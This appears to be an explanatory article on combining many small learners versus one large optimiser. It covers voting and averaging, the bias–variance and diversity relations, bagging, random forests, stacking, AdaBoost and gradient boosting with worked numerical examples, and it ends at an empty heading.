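# Combining many small learners in place of one large optimiser

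## What does it mean to use many small learners instead of one large optimiser?

Machine learning programs get better at a task by using data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. One way to build such a program is to train a monolithic model, a single model that does the entire task and is trained as a whole towards one objective. Another is to combine the outputs of a group of learners, where a learner is any model or program that changes its behaviour with data or feedback. A random forest, for example, is a group of hundreds of small decision trees that vote on an answer. The swarms of AI agents that companies ran in 2026 are also groups of learners, in a looser sense.

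### Models, losses and optimisers

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a pizza shop's model predicts delivery times in minutes by multiplying the distance in kilometres by one parameter, *w*. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and a common choice is the square of the error. With *w* = 3, the model predicts 6 minutes for a 2-kilometre delivery. If the delivery took 10 minutes, the error is 4 and the loss is 16.

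Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. The standard method, gradient descent, works out how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes (the gradient) and then moves every parameter a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss averaged over the training examples, and η for the step size. For the pizza model, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves *w* from 3 to 3.8. The prediction rises to 7.6 minutes and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. Large neural networks learn in essentially the same way, but with billions of parameters instead of one.

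The optimiser is the procedure that takes these steps, and the model is what they produce. The shop can discard the optimiser once training is over and keep using the model. People often confuse the two, which does little harm until they need to count how many of each a system has. A system can contain many models and still have only one optimiser, if a single loss and a single update procedure govern all the parameters.

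The goal of training is to predict new cases well, and a low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee that. A model with a lot of freedom can learn chance details of its data, such as the puncture that made one delivery late, and then do worse on new cases. This is called overfitting, and engineers check for it by testing the model on data kept out of training. Many large networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example exactly. Many do so and still predict new cases well, so size alone doesn't prove overfitting. Still, overfitting is one of the older reasons for combining learners, because models trained on different samples learn different chance details, and averaging their predictions reduces the effect of those details.

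### What a group of learners can combine

The most familiar way to combine learners is to combine their predictions. A family that checks three weather apps before a picnic and packs umbrellas if two of them show rain is using an ensemble, a group of learners whose answers to the same question are combined into one. The method of combining them is called the aggregation rule, and here it is a majority vote. The vote helps only if the apps sometimes disagree, which researchers call diversity. If all three apps buy their forecast from the same weather service, they will be wrong on the same days. Their error correlation (how far two learners tend to be wrong on the same cases) is then close to total, and checking all three is about as useful as checking one.

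Another way to combine learners is to average their parameters, or their gradients, which produces a single model. This is like two bakers sharing a recipe. After a day's baking, one thinks the bread needs five more minutes in the oven and the other thinks it needs one minute less. They add the average, two minutes, to the recipe's baking time, and the next morning both bake from the new recipe.

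Averaging parameters gives the same result as averaging predictions for the one-parameter pizza model, but generally not for neural networks. Suppose a model computes *a* × *b* × *x*, and one learner ends up with *a* = 4, *b* = 1 while another ends up with *a* = 1, *b* = 4. Both multiply their input by 4, so the average of their predictions is also 4*x*. But averaging their parameters gives *a* = 2.5, *b* = 2.5, and that model multiplies its input by 6.25. Engineers who combine parameters therefore usually start every learner from the same point and average often.

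A group of learners can also choose which member acts in each situation. Similarly, a household with a dripping tap calls a plumber instead of averaging the advice of a plumber and an electrician. The group's performance then depends on choosing the right learner. A mixture-of-experts network works this way on a small scale, using a gate to send each input to a few of its many subnetworks.

Finally, learners can work through traces that they leave in a shared environment. People who cut across a lawn wear a path into it, and later walkers follow the path and deepen it without anyone planning it. Biologists call this stigmergy when ants do it with scent. Software agents, which are learners or programs that choose actions over several steps (nowadays often language models with tools), can do something similar. Google Antigravity's documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a command that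 starts a group of named agents, which split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. A message board is a slightly impure case, since the agents write messages for one another on purpose, while walkers leave a path without meaning to.

Pal, Wang and Buehler compared language-model agents that shared a world, which served as their external memory, with agents that worked alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *SwarmWorld*, quotes their conclusion that the swarm's advantage was "bounded". Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a whole stock of technologies. It helped less when the aim was to find one record-setting object, as one might expect, since a single find needs no upkeep.

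### From one optimiser to many

Having many parts does not imply having many optimisers. The usual arrangements run from a single network to agents that pursue separate goals:

| Arrangement | Separate optimisers | Where the parts meet |
|---|---|---|
| One network | One | No separate parts |
| Mixture-of-experts network | One | Inside the network, on every input |
| Many workers training one model | One, or nearly so | At each exchange of gradients or parameters |
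| Independently trained ensemble | One per member | When the aggregation rule combines the answers |
| Agents with their own goals | Anything from one to one per agent | In messages and a shared environment |

The name "mixture of experts" misleads people most. In the usual design, one loss trains the gate and all the experts together, so the experts are parts of one model rather than independent learners.

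Many machines that train one model are a similar case, and here the arithmetic settles it. Give the pizza shop a second worker, who holds the record of a 4-kilometre delivery that took 16 minutes. At *w* = 3 this worker's gradient is 2 × 4 × (12 − 16) = −32. The first worker's was −16, the average is −24, and the shared parameter moves from 3 to 4.2. One machine with both records would have taken exactly the same step, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. For K workers with equal shares of the data,

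∇L(θ) = (1/K) × [∇L₁(θ) + … + ∇L_K(θ)]

Splitting training across a thousand workers makes it faster but doesn't produce a second, independent model. In federated training, phones or hospitals each take several steps on their own data before the results are averaged, so the process is only roughly equivalent to using one large optimiser.

In an independently trained ensemble, each member has its own loss and its own run of gradient descent, and the members interact only when the aggregation rule combines their answers. An engineer could instead train the same members jointly to lower the loss of their averaged answer, but that would be one optimiser. The two systems would look identical from outside, so counting the optimisers requires knowing how the system was trained.

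At the extreme, the learners need not share a loss at all. The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, has 27 agents that work eight hours a day, each on its own virtual computer, and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich (2026) followed them as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents spend one to three weeks at a time on goals such as reducing global poverty, and every few weeks they may choose their own. One such goal was to build a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. Kozobarich says the project is closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, so it can illustrate this arrangement but can't show that it works better than another.

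Agents from different companies may also serve conflicting interests. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare them to a fishing fleet in which 90 boats turn back to spare some whales and 10 sail on and take the catch. They argue that good behaviour by individual members does not guarantee good behaviour by the group, partly because no real environment will contain only well-behaved members.

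Even a huge group of agents can have one optimiser behind it, since an agent's goal may come from written instructions rather than training. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents ran on one unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes steering groups of agents towards different approaches and then pooling their insights, over 88 hours. Since the agents were not separately trained learners, any diversity among them must have come largely from those instructions, from chance, and from what each agent had read and tried so far.

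### From Minsky to the swarms of 2026

In 1962 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context wherever it goes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert came to the opposite view at MIT, where in the late 1960s they and their students built a robot that copied structures of children's blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) recounts that no single method worked well by itself even for making out a block's shape, and that the robot ended up needing hundreds of little programs. Minsky developed this experience into a theory of the human mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which many small, mindless processes together produce intelligence. Few people tried to implement much of the theory, Singh notes, but researchers in distributed AI and then in multi-agent systems worked on how separate programs should communicate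 and coordinate. Statisticians came to ensembles separately, mostly in the 1990s, because combined predictions were more accurate. The study of swarms, in which many members follow local rules or exchange messages with no member in charge, grew out of work on robots and embodied AI, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By 2026 the members were often language models, and people had begun to let them do the organising as well. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected that humans would need to design the division of labour among agents, much as managers design a company, but concluded that AI systems can learn this too.

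*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) credits language-model agents with reviving Minsky's vision. That seems only half right. Each of Minsky's "agents" did one tiny job, such as finding a block or grasping it. He insisted that none of them be intelligent, and he replaced any agent that had to do something complicated with a society of simpler ones, because otherwise the theory would assume the intelligence it was meant to explain. A language model that can write a whole program unaided is the kind of part he ruled out. Minsky wanted to explain how skill could arise from parts that lack it, whereas the parts of today's swarms are already skilled, and the open question is whether using more of them is worth the cost of running them.

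Some people expect many small learners to do better than one large optimiser because learners that make different mistakes can correct one another, and because a group can keep working while one part fails or retrains. Giansiracusa's *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) goes further and places the frontier of AI in what a colony of models can accomplish together. Others are doubtful because learners built from the same data tend to share their mistakes, and because each added agent changes the budget and context that the others work with. The second problem is part of why Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) calls multi-agent systems hard to get working.

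Differences in computation complicate any test of these views. Running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one model of the same size, so the fair comparison for five small models is often one model that uses as much computation as all five. A comparison on a matched budget gives both systems the same computation, parameters or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), and it matters which of these the experimenter held equal.

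### Robustness and adaptation

Many claims for groups of learners are about robustness or adaptation, and writers often confuse the two. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when something goes wrong, and it depends on what goes wrong. For example, an email spam filter in which five learners vote may be robust to one kind of failure but not another.

- The inputs may change, say because the company opens an office in Lisbon and mail starts to arrive in Portuguese. The tester feeds the filter the new kind of mail, with no retraining, and measures how much accuracy it loses.
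- The inputs may be hostile. A spammer rewrites a message again and again until it gets through, so average accuracy is the wrong measure here, and the tester has to search for the worst case.
- A member may fail. One of the five learners may crash, or it may be a Byzantine member, a participant that can send arbitrary or deliberately harmful outputs. The tester disables or corrupts members and watches the vote.

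Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. A group of five learners with the same blind spot can keep working after any one of them crashes, yet all five can miss the same rewritten message.

Adaptation is measured by how much new data or time a system needs to recover after a change. The change is often drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers shifts, as when staff start reporting a newsletter they used to want as spam. If a spam filter's error rate was e₀ before the change, the recovery time is how long the error rate takes to return to within a small margin of e₀ and stay there. *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2025) uses a similar measure and reports that forecasts of a patient's blood oxygen recovered after about 10 minutes with a network of small agents and about 200 minutes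 with a monolithic model.

A recovery time means little without the error rate that goes with it, because a filter that was inaccurate to begin with has less accuracy to regain and may recover quickly while still making many errors. It also matters whether recovery is measured in minutes or in readings, since ten minutes contains 600 readings at one per second but only 10 at one per minute.

A system can be robust or adaptive without being both. Five frozen learners may keep working after one is lost, but they never adapt. A spam filter that retrains every hour on users' reports adapts quickly, which lets a spammer with enough fake accounts teach it to block legitimate mail within hours.

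## Why can a vote or an average beat the learners in it?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote is right when every voter has the same chance of being right. Suppose three spam filters each judge 60% of messages correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of messages, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right on 64.8%. With eleven such filters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

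Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority of a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is right more often, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Eleven independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time, so any one of them would do better deciding alone.

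Real learners are rarely independent. Suppose that on half of all messages the eleven filters copy a shared blocklist, which is right 60% of the time, and that they judge the other half independently. The majority is then right on about 68% of messages, and adding more filters cannot raise that above 80%. A vote also cannot choose an answer that no member gave, so it is wrong whenever every member is wrong.

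An overall accuracy above 50% isn't enough either. If each filter is always right on the easy 30% of messages but right only 45% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 61.5%. Yet a very large group of these filters, voting independently, gets almost every hard message wrong and ends up near 30%. The vote is right only when the right answer is the members' most common answer on the case in question. Breiman (1996) concluded in *Bagging Predictors* that voting can make a good classifier nearly optimal but can make a poor one worse.

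### Averages and the floor under them

When the answer is a number, an ensemble can average its members' predictions, and averaging reduces their scatter. The usual measure of scatter is the variance, written σ²: the average squared distance between a learner's prediction and the prediction it would make on average over many possible training sets. Suppose M learners all have variance σ², and the error correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their sum has M terms of σ², one for each learner, and M(M − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by M to get the average divides its variance by M²:

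Variance of the average = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Only the second part shrinks as M grows. With ρ = 0.3, averaging ten learners gives 0.37 times the variance of one, averaging a hundred gives 0.307 times, and adding more can never bring it below 0.30. If the pizza shop's delivery forecasts typically scatter by 5 minutes, the average of ten scatters by about 3.0 minutes, compared with 1.6 if the forecasts were independent. The shop's ten learners reduce the variance only as much as 2.7 independent ones would. Making the learners less correlated would help more than adding learners, since halving the correlation to 0.15 would cut the variance for ten learners to 0.235 times that of one, lower than any number of learners could reach with a correlation of 0.3.

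The formula covers only scatter. Suppose none of the learners uses weather data, so on rainy nights each predicts 4 minutes too few on average. This systematic part of the error is called bias, and it adds 4² = 16 to the expected squared error, however many learners the shop averages and even if their scatter is uncorrelated. On a rainy night, one learner has an expected squared error of 16 + 25 = 41, and the average of ten has 16 + 9.25 = 25.25.

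### What disagreement is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an exact relation between an ensemble's error and its members' disagreement. Write y for the true answer, qᵢ for member i's prediction and q̄ for the average prediction. Then

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their average squared difference from their mean prediction. This follows because each member's error, qᵢ − y, is its difference from the mean prediction plus the mean prediction's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging it over the members eliminates the cross term, because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

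Here are three pairs of forecasts for a delivery that took 10 minutes:

| Two forecasts | Their average | Average member error (squared) | Spread | Ensemble error (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 and 20 | 14 | 52 | 36 | 16 |

The pairs 8 and 14, and 6 and 8, have equally good members on average, but 8 and 14 are on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors partly cancel. Because the spread can't be negative, the ensemble never does worse than its average member. It can easily do worse than its best member. The forecast of 8 minutes has a squared error of 4, which beats the averaged forecast in two of the three rows.

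Making learners disagree more does not always improve the ensemble. In the last row of the table, moving one forecast from 14 to 20 quadruples the spread but adds even more to the average member's error, so the ensemble gets worse. Krogh and Vedelsby saw a milder version of this when they trained five small networks on 200 examples of a simple wave. They withheld a different 40 examples from each network to make the networks differ more. Each network then had less to learn from, and the ensemble's error was the same as with nothing withheld. In their other experiments, withholding examples could raise or lower the error.

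An engineer can measure the spread on unlabelled cases, because calculating it doesn't require the true answer. If the members disagree widely on a case, the average member must be badly wrong there, but agreement proves little, since the members may all be wrong together. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose new training examples, each time adding the one of 800 candidates on which five networks disagreed most. The networks learned the wave with fewer examples than when the choice was random.

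All of this holds for squared error and a plain average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to a whole family of losses, with an equation that averages over possible training sets:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the part of the loss that no predictor could avoid. The family includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities, which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to what happened. The loss determines both the form of the diversity term and how predictions must be combined for the equation to hold. For cross-entropy, they must be combined with a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Two filters that put the chance of spam at 0.70 and 0.97 combine to about 0.90 this way, while a plain average gives 0.835.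 Plain averaging of probabilities still never does worse than the average member on this loss, but the size of the gain depends on the true answer.

Wood and colleagues also proved that when all members come from the same family of models, diversity can't exceed their average variance, so at best it cancels the variance and leaves the bias. They conclude that engineers should stop trying to maximise diversity and treat it as one side of a three-way trade-off with bias and variance. Their experiment with handwritten digits supports this. An ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units each was more diverse than an ensemble of networks with 100, but the larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble performed better.

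Majority votes fall outside the family. Suppose five filters split three to two. If the three are right, the members' average error is 40% and the vote's is zero, so the disagreement helped. If the three are wrong, the average error is 60% and the vote's is 100%, so the same amount of disagreement hurt. Wood and colleagues proved that, for right-or-wrong scoring, the gain over the average member depends on the true answer under any rule for combining answers. Measuring an ensemble's diversity without checking its accuracy therefore shows little about how well it performs.

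### Bagging and random forests

The learners need to differ from one another, but most people have only one set of training data. Breiman's bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", makes imitation data sets from the real one. The program draws N cases at random from the N training cases, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases turn up several times, and about 37% don't turn up at all, because the chance of missing a given case N times in a row is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or roughly 1/e. The program trains one learner on this resample, repeats the process a few dozen times, and then combines the learners' answers by vote or average.

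The method suits decision trees. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case (is the customer more than 3 kilometres away? is it Friday?) and then makes a prediction. During training, the program chooses each question to separate the cases as well as possible at that point. Changing a few cases can change the first question and therefore all the later ones, so trees have a large variance, which averaging can reduce.

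On a simulated waveform classification task where the lowest possible error rate was 14%, Breiman found that a single tree was wrong 29.1% of the time and 50 bagged trees 19.3%. Ten trees reached 21.8% and 25 reached 19.4%, while 100 did no better than 50. The variance formula predicts this flattening. Across eleven classification data sets, bagging cut the error rate by between 6% and 77%.

Bagging did not help nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training case. On all six data sets that Breiman tried, the error rate was the same with bagging as without. The most similar case appears in about 63% of the resamples, so most members nearly always give the same answer as the original classifier. Breiman wrote that bagging helps most when small changes in the training data can change a learner's predictions a lot.

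Bagged trees still resemble one another. If distance is by far the best predictor of delivery time, nearly every resample produces a tree that asks about distance first. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, added a second source of randomness to break up this pattern:

1. Draw a resample of the training cases, as in bagging.
2. At each point where the tree needs a question, pick a few features at random and choose the best question about those features only.
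3. Grow the tree to full size, without trimming it.
4. Repeat for a hundred or more trees, and let them vote or average their predictions.

Some trees now have to start with a question about the day of the week or the driver, so their errors overlap less with those of the other trees. Each tree also becomes less accurate, because it often can't use the best question. Breiman showed this trade-off on artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, each carrying very little information. The best possible error rate was 1.0%.

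| Features tried at each question | Average error of one tree | Correlation between trees | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.012 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.045 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.065 | 2.8% |

The least correlated trees made the worst forest, although that forest was still improving slowly when Breiman stopped it at 2,500 trees. With ten classes, trees that are wrong 60% of the time can form a forest that is wrong only 2.8% of the time, even though they don't meet Condorcet's condition. Those trees are still better than random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. Their wrong votes are scattered over nine classes, and the right answer needs only more votes than any other single class.

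On a smaller data set of sonar readings, however, the trees became more alike but no stronger beyond about four features per question, and the forest's error gradually rose. Breiman also proved that when a forest predicts numbers, its expected squared error is at most the average tree's error multiplied by the correlation between the trees' errors, provided the trees' predictions are right on average over all inputs.

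Averaging cannot reduce the bias that trees share, with either kind of randomness. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) explains that a forest has exactly the same bias as any one of its trees, while its variance is roughly one tree's variance multiplied by the correlation between trees. In an experiment on Californian house prices, Wood and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.47 for one tree of limited depth, 0.30 for thirty bagged trees of full depth and 0.28 for a random forest of thirty. About 0.28 of the bagged trees' 0.30 came from bias and any noise in the prices, so thousands more trees could have removed only about another 0.02.

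People disagree over whether random forests reduce bias as well as variance. *Random boosting and random^2 forests* (2020) gives the traditional account, in which forests work by reducing variance and the correlation between trees never reaches zero in practice. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (2024) argues that randomization can lower bias too. In the simulations in *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024), random feature choice usually raises bias but sometimes lowers both bias and variance, though the fall in bias may be specific to certain models. The two accounts are compatible because they make different comparisons. A forest can't have less bias than its own trees, but those trees can have less bias than the ones bagging would have grown from the same data.

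### Stacking

An average can cancel bias when its members lean in different directions, which is a reason to combine different kinds of learner. If one kind overestimates delivery times by 4 minutes on rainy nights and another underestimates them by 4, their average is unbiased. But learners of different kinds are often of unequal quality too, and equal weights then waste the better ones. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training a further learner, the combiner, to work out from data how to use the members' predictions. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, used this version of the procedure:

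1. Split the training data into ten parts.
2. For each part, train every member on the other nine and record its predictions for the part it hasn't seen.
3. Train the combiner on the recorded predictions, with the known answers as its targets.
4. Retrain every member on all the data. For a new case, pass the members' predictions to the combiner, which gives the final answer.

Plain averaging is one special case, in which the combiner gives every member equal weight without using the recorded predictions. Picking the member with the best record is another.

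Stacking can go wrong if an engineer skips the second step and trains the combiner on predictions for cases the members have already seen. A member that had memorised every delivery in the shop's records would make no errors on them, so it would get all the weight, even though it might be useless on the next order. *pystacked* (2022), which describes a stacking program for the statistics package Stata, gives this as the reason for using held-out predictions. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 data sets, found that stacking on held-out predictions made the measured performance slightly too low. The study had predicted the opposite, that information about the answers would leak through to the combiner and make a stacked model look better in tests than it is.

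The combiner can also overfit, because it is itself a learner with limited data. Wolpert called averaging a "dumb" combiner and expected more sophisticated ones to do better, perhaps by a lot. Ting and Witten tested four combiners on ten data sets, with a decision tree, a simple probabilistic classifier and a nearest-neighbour method as the members. On nine data sets, a linear combiner, which adds up the members' class probabilities with learned weights, did better than picking the best member, and it tied on the tenth. A decision tree used as the combiner did worse than picking the best member on seven of the ten.

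The tree did worst on a task with ten classes and only 200 training cases. The combiner's inputs were 30 probabilities, ten from each member, and a tree could fit many accidental patterns in them. The tree's error rate was 41.7%, against 32.8% for picking the best member and 31.3% for the linear combiner. On a different task with 20,000 cases, even the tree beat the best member, with an error rate of 22.3% against 25.0%, and the linear combiner's was 20.7%. The linear combiner's advantage was statistically significant on the four largest data sets, so stacking seems to help mainly where data are plentiful.

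Many engineers limit the combiner further by requiring weights that are never negative and add up to one, which makes it a weighted average. Some members may then get zero weight, which Krogh and Vedelsby noted can be the best choice for a member that is too inaccurate or too similar to the rest.

Other engineers stack learners in several layers, each trained on the predictions of the one before. This creates more chances to overfit. According to *PSEO* (2025), if one combiner overfits and the next layer fails to correct it, the errors can pass from layer to layer, and performance on new data declines with depth. One remedy it proposes is to randomly hide some of the previous layer's predictions during training, so that no combiner can rely too heavily on any one of them.

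## How does boosting build a strong learner from weak ones?

Boosting trains its learners one after another, and each new learner concentrates on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong, whereas bagging and stacking train their members without regard to one another's mistakes. The learners in boosting can therefore be weak, which means they are reliably but only slightly more accurate than guessing. The amount by which a learner beats guessing is its edge, *g*. For example, a spam filter that is right on 60% of messages, where guessing would be right on 50%, has an edge of 0.1.

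In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a weak learner can always be turned into a strong learner, one that can reach any accuracy short of 100% given enough data. Both kinds of learner must succeed on every possible mix of cases.

The obvious method, running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, can fail. *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988), a class project, gives an example. Recast in terms of spam, the example has five yes-or-no features, and a message is spam exactly when it has the first one. The learner starts with a rule that requires all five features. It drops a requirement whenever it encounters a spam message that lacks that feature, and it stops once the rule catches more than half of all spam. Of the spam messages, 51% lack only the second feature, 24% only the third, 24% only the fourth and 1% only the fifth. Nearly every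 run stops before encountering one of the rare messages, so nearly every rule still requires the fifth feature, and the vote misses that 1% of spam however many rules are included.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the answer to Kearns and Valiant's question is nevertheless yes. The proof changes the training cases between runs:

1. Train the first learner on ordinary cases.
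2. Train the second on a mix in which the first learner is right half the time, so that copying it would be no better than guessing.
3. Train the third only on cases where the first two disagree.
4. Let the three vote.

If each learner has an error rate of at most *a* on its own training mix, the vote's error rate is at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³. For *a* = 0.4 that is 0.352, the same as for a vote of three independent filters that are each right 60% of the time. Schapire didn't have to assume independence, because the way the training cases are chosen replaces that assumption. Each trio can then serve as a single learner in a larger trio. Six levels of voting lower the bound from 40% to 35.2%, 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%, and require up to 729 runs of the weak learner.

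### AdaBoost on six pizza orders

Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced a more practical method, AdaBoost, in 1995. It keeps a weight for every training example and works like this:

1. Give each of the *m* examples a weight of 1/*m*.
2. Train a weak learner on the weighted examples.
3. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This is its weighted error, *e*.
4. Give the learner a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − *e*)/*e*).
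5. Multiply the weights of the examples it got wrong by exp(α) and the rest by exp(−α), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for *T* rounds. The final answer is the one with the larger total vote.

A learner with a weighted error of 0.1 gets a vote of 1.10, one with an error of 0.4 gets 0.20, and one that does no better than guessing gets zero.

Suppose the pizza shop wants to use the time of an order to predict whether it will arrive late. The shop has records of six orders, one for each hour from 5 to 10 pm, and the orders at 7, 8 and 9 were late. The weak learner is a one-split tree, which compares the time with a single cut-off, so it can't predict that orders will be late from 7 to 9 but on time both before and after.

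In the first round, the best tree predicts that orders after 6:30 will be late. It is wrong only about the 10 pm order, so *e* = 1/6 and its vote is ½ ln 5 = 0.80. Reweighting multiplies the 10 pm order's weight by √5 and divides the others by √5. After rescaling, the 10 pm order has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.1 each. Each round's reweighting leaves the latest tree wrong on exactly half of the total weight, so training the same tree again would gain nothing.

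The second tree predicts that orders before 9:30 will be late (*e* = 0.2, vote 0.69). The third has its cut-off after closing time and predicts that no order will be late (*e* = 0.1875, vote 0.73).

| Order time | Late? | Weight of each, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total vote for "late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 pm | No | 0.167 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| 7, 8 and 9 pm | Yes | 0.167 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | +0.76 |
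| 10 pm | No | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.3125 | −0.62 |

Together, the three trees get all six orders right, although individually they make one, two and three errors.

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives an upper bound on AdaBoost's training error. If every learner has an edge of at least *g*, meaning that its error *e* on its own weighted examples is at most ½ − *g*, then the vote after *T* rounds misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−2*Tg*²) of the training examples. The bound follows from giving each example a loss of exp(−*v*), where *v* is the total vote for its correct answer minus the total vote against it. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never below the error rate. Each round multiplies the average loss by 2√(*e*(1 − *e*)), which is at most √(1 − 4*g*²) and therefore at most exp(−2*g*²).

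With 1,000 examples, a single mistake is an error rate of 0.001, so any bound below 0.001 means no mistakes. For *g* = 0.1, this requires exp(−0.02*T*) < 0.001, or *T* > 6.91/0.02 ≈ 345, so about 350 rounds are enough. Halving the edge would quadruple the number of rounds needed. At the original edge, a million examples would need only twice as many rounds as 1,000.

### Why more rounds can keep helping

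AdaBoost can keep improving on new examples after the vote fits every training example, even though the extra learners might be expected to cause overfitting. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) boosted full decision trees on a letter-recognition task. The vote made no training errors after five trees, but its error rate on new letters kept falling, from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% with 1,000 trees. By then the ensemble had more than two million tree nodes. A single tree had an error rate of 13.8%, and 1,000 bagged trees had 6.6%.

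Their explanation is based on the margin, which is the vote for the right answer minus the vote for the most popular wrong answer, as a fraction of the total vote. It runs from −1 to 1, and the combined vote is right when the margin is positive. In the pizza example, the 10 pm order has a margin of 0.62/2.23 = 0.28. After five rounds on the letters, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. The votes were becoming less close even though the training error had stopped changing.

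Large margins make a big ensemble behave like a small one, which has less room to overfit. A modest random sample of the 1,000 trees, favouring those with larger votes, would nearly always give the same answer as the full ensemble wherever the margin was large. Schapire and colleagues used this argument to derive a bound on the error rate for new cases, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of learners.

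The margin account explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts numbers. Schapire and colleagues called their bounds too loose for practical predictions, and Breiman later found that one ensemble could have better margins than another throughout and still do worse on new cases. Later work shifted the emphasis from the smallest margin to the whole distribution of margins (Gao and Zhou, 2010). Boosting does sometimes overfit when it runs for too long.

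### Gradient boosting

AdaBoost lowers its exponential loss a little with each learner, much as gradient descent lowers a loss by adjusting parameters. Gradient boosting applies the same idea to other losses. The program works out, for each training example, which change in the prediction would reduce the loss fastest. It then trains a small tree to predict those changes and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running prediction. For squared error, the change is proportional to the remaining error.

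Suppose four deliveries of 1, 2, 4 and 5 kilometres took 10, 14, 24 and 32 minutes. The program starts by predicting the average, 20 minutes, for all of them, which leaves errors of −10, −6, +4 and +12. The best one-split tree divides the deliveries at 3 kilometres and predicts −8 for the short ones and +8 for the long ones. Adding half of its output gives predictions of 16, 16, 24 and 24. The remaining errors are −6, −2, 0 and +8, so the next tree splits between 4 and 5 kilometres to separate the delivery with the largest error. The mean squared error falls from 74 to 26 after one tree and to 10 after two.

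Boosting can therefore remove bias that averaging leaves in place, such as the rainy-night underestimates, because each new tree is trained to correct the mistakes that the earlier trees share. Schapire and colleagues found cases where boosting increased variance but still lowered overall error.

The trees in a boosted ensemble are also less independent than you might expect from their number. Each tree is a successive step in minimising a single loss, so in terms of how many optimisers are involved, the ensemble is closer to one large model than to a random forest.

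Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use gradient boosting mainly for tabular data, often with hundreds or thousands of trees. In *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024) wrote that such programs often achieve state-of-the-art results with little or no data cleaning. Alternatives include tabular neural networks and tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. In *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, Høgsgaard (2026) describes a more specific use for boosted trees, on tabular problems where, for instance, a single prediction must be made quickly. Neither paper compared boosted trees with neural networks, so these remarks are evidence of how people use boosting rather than of which method is more accurate.

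### When the edge disappears

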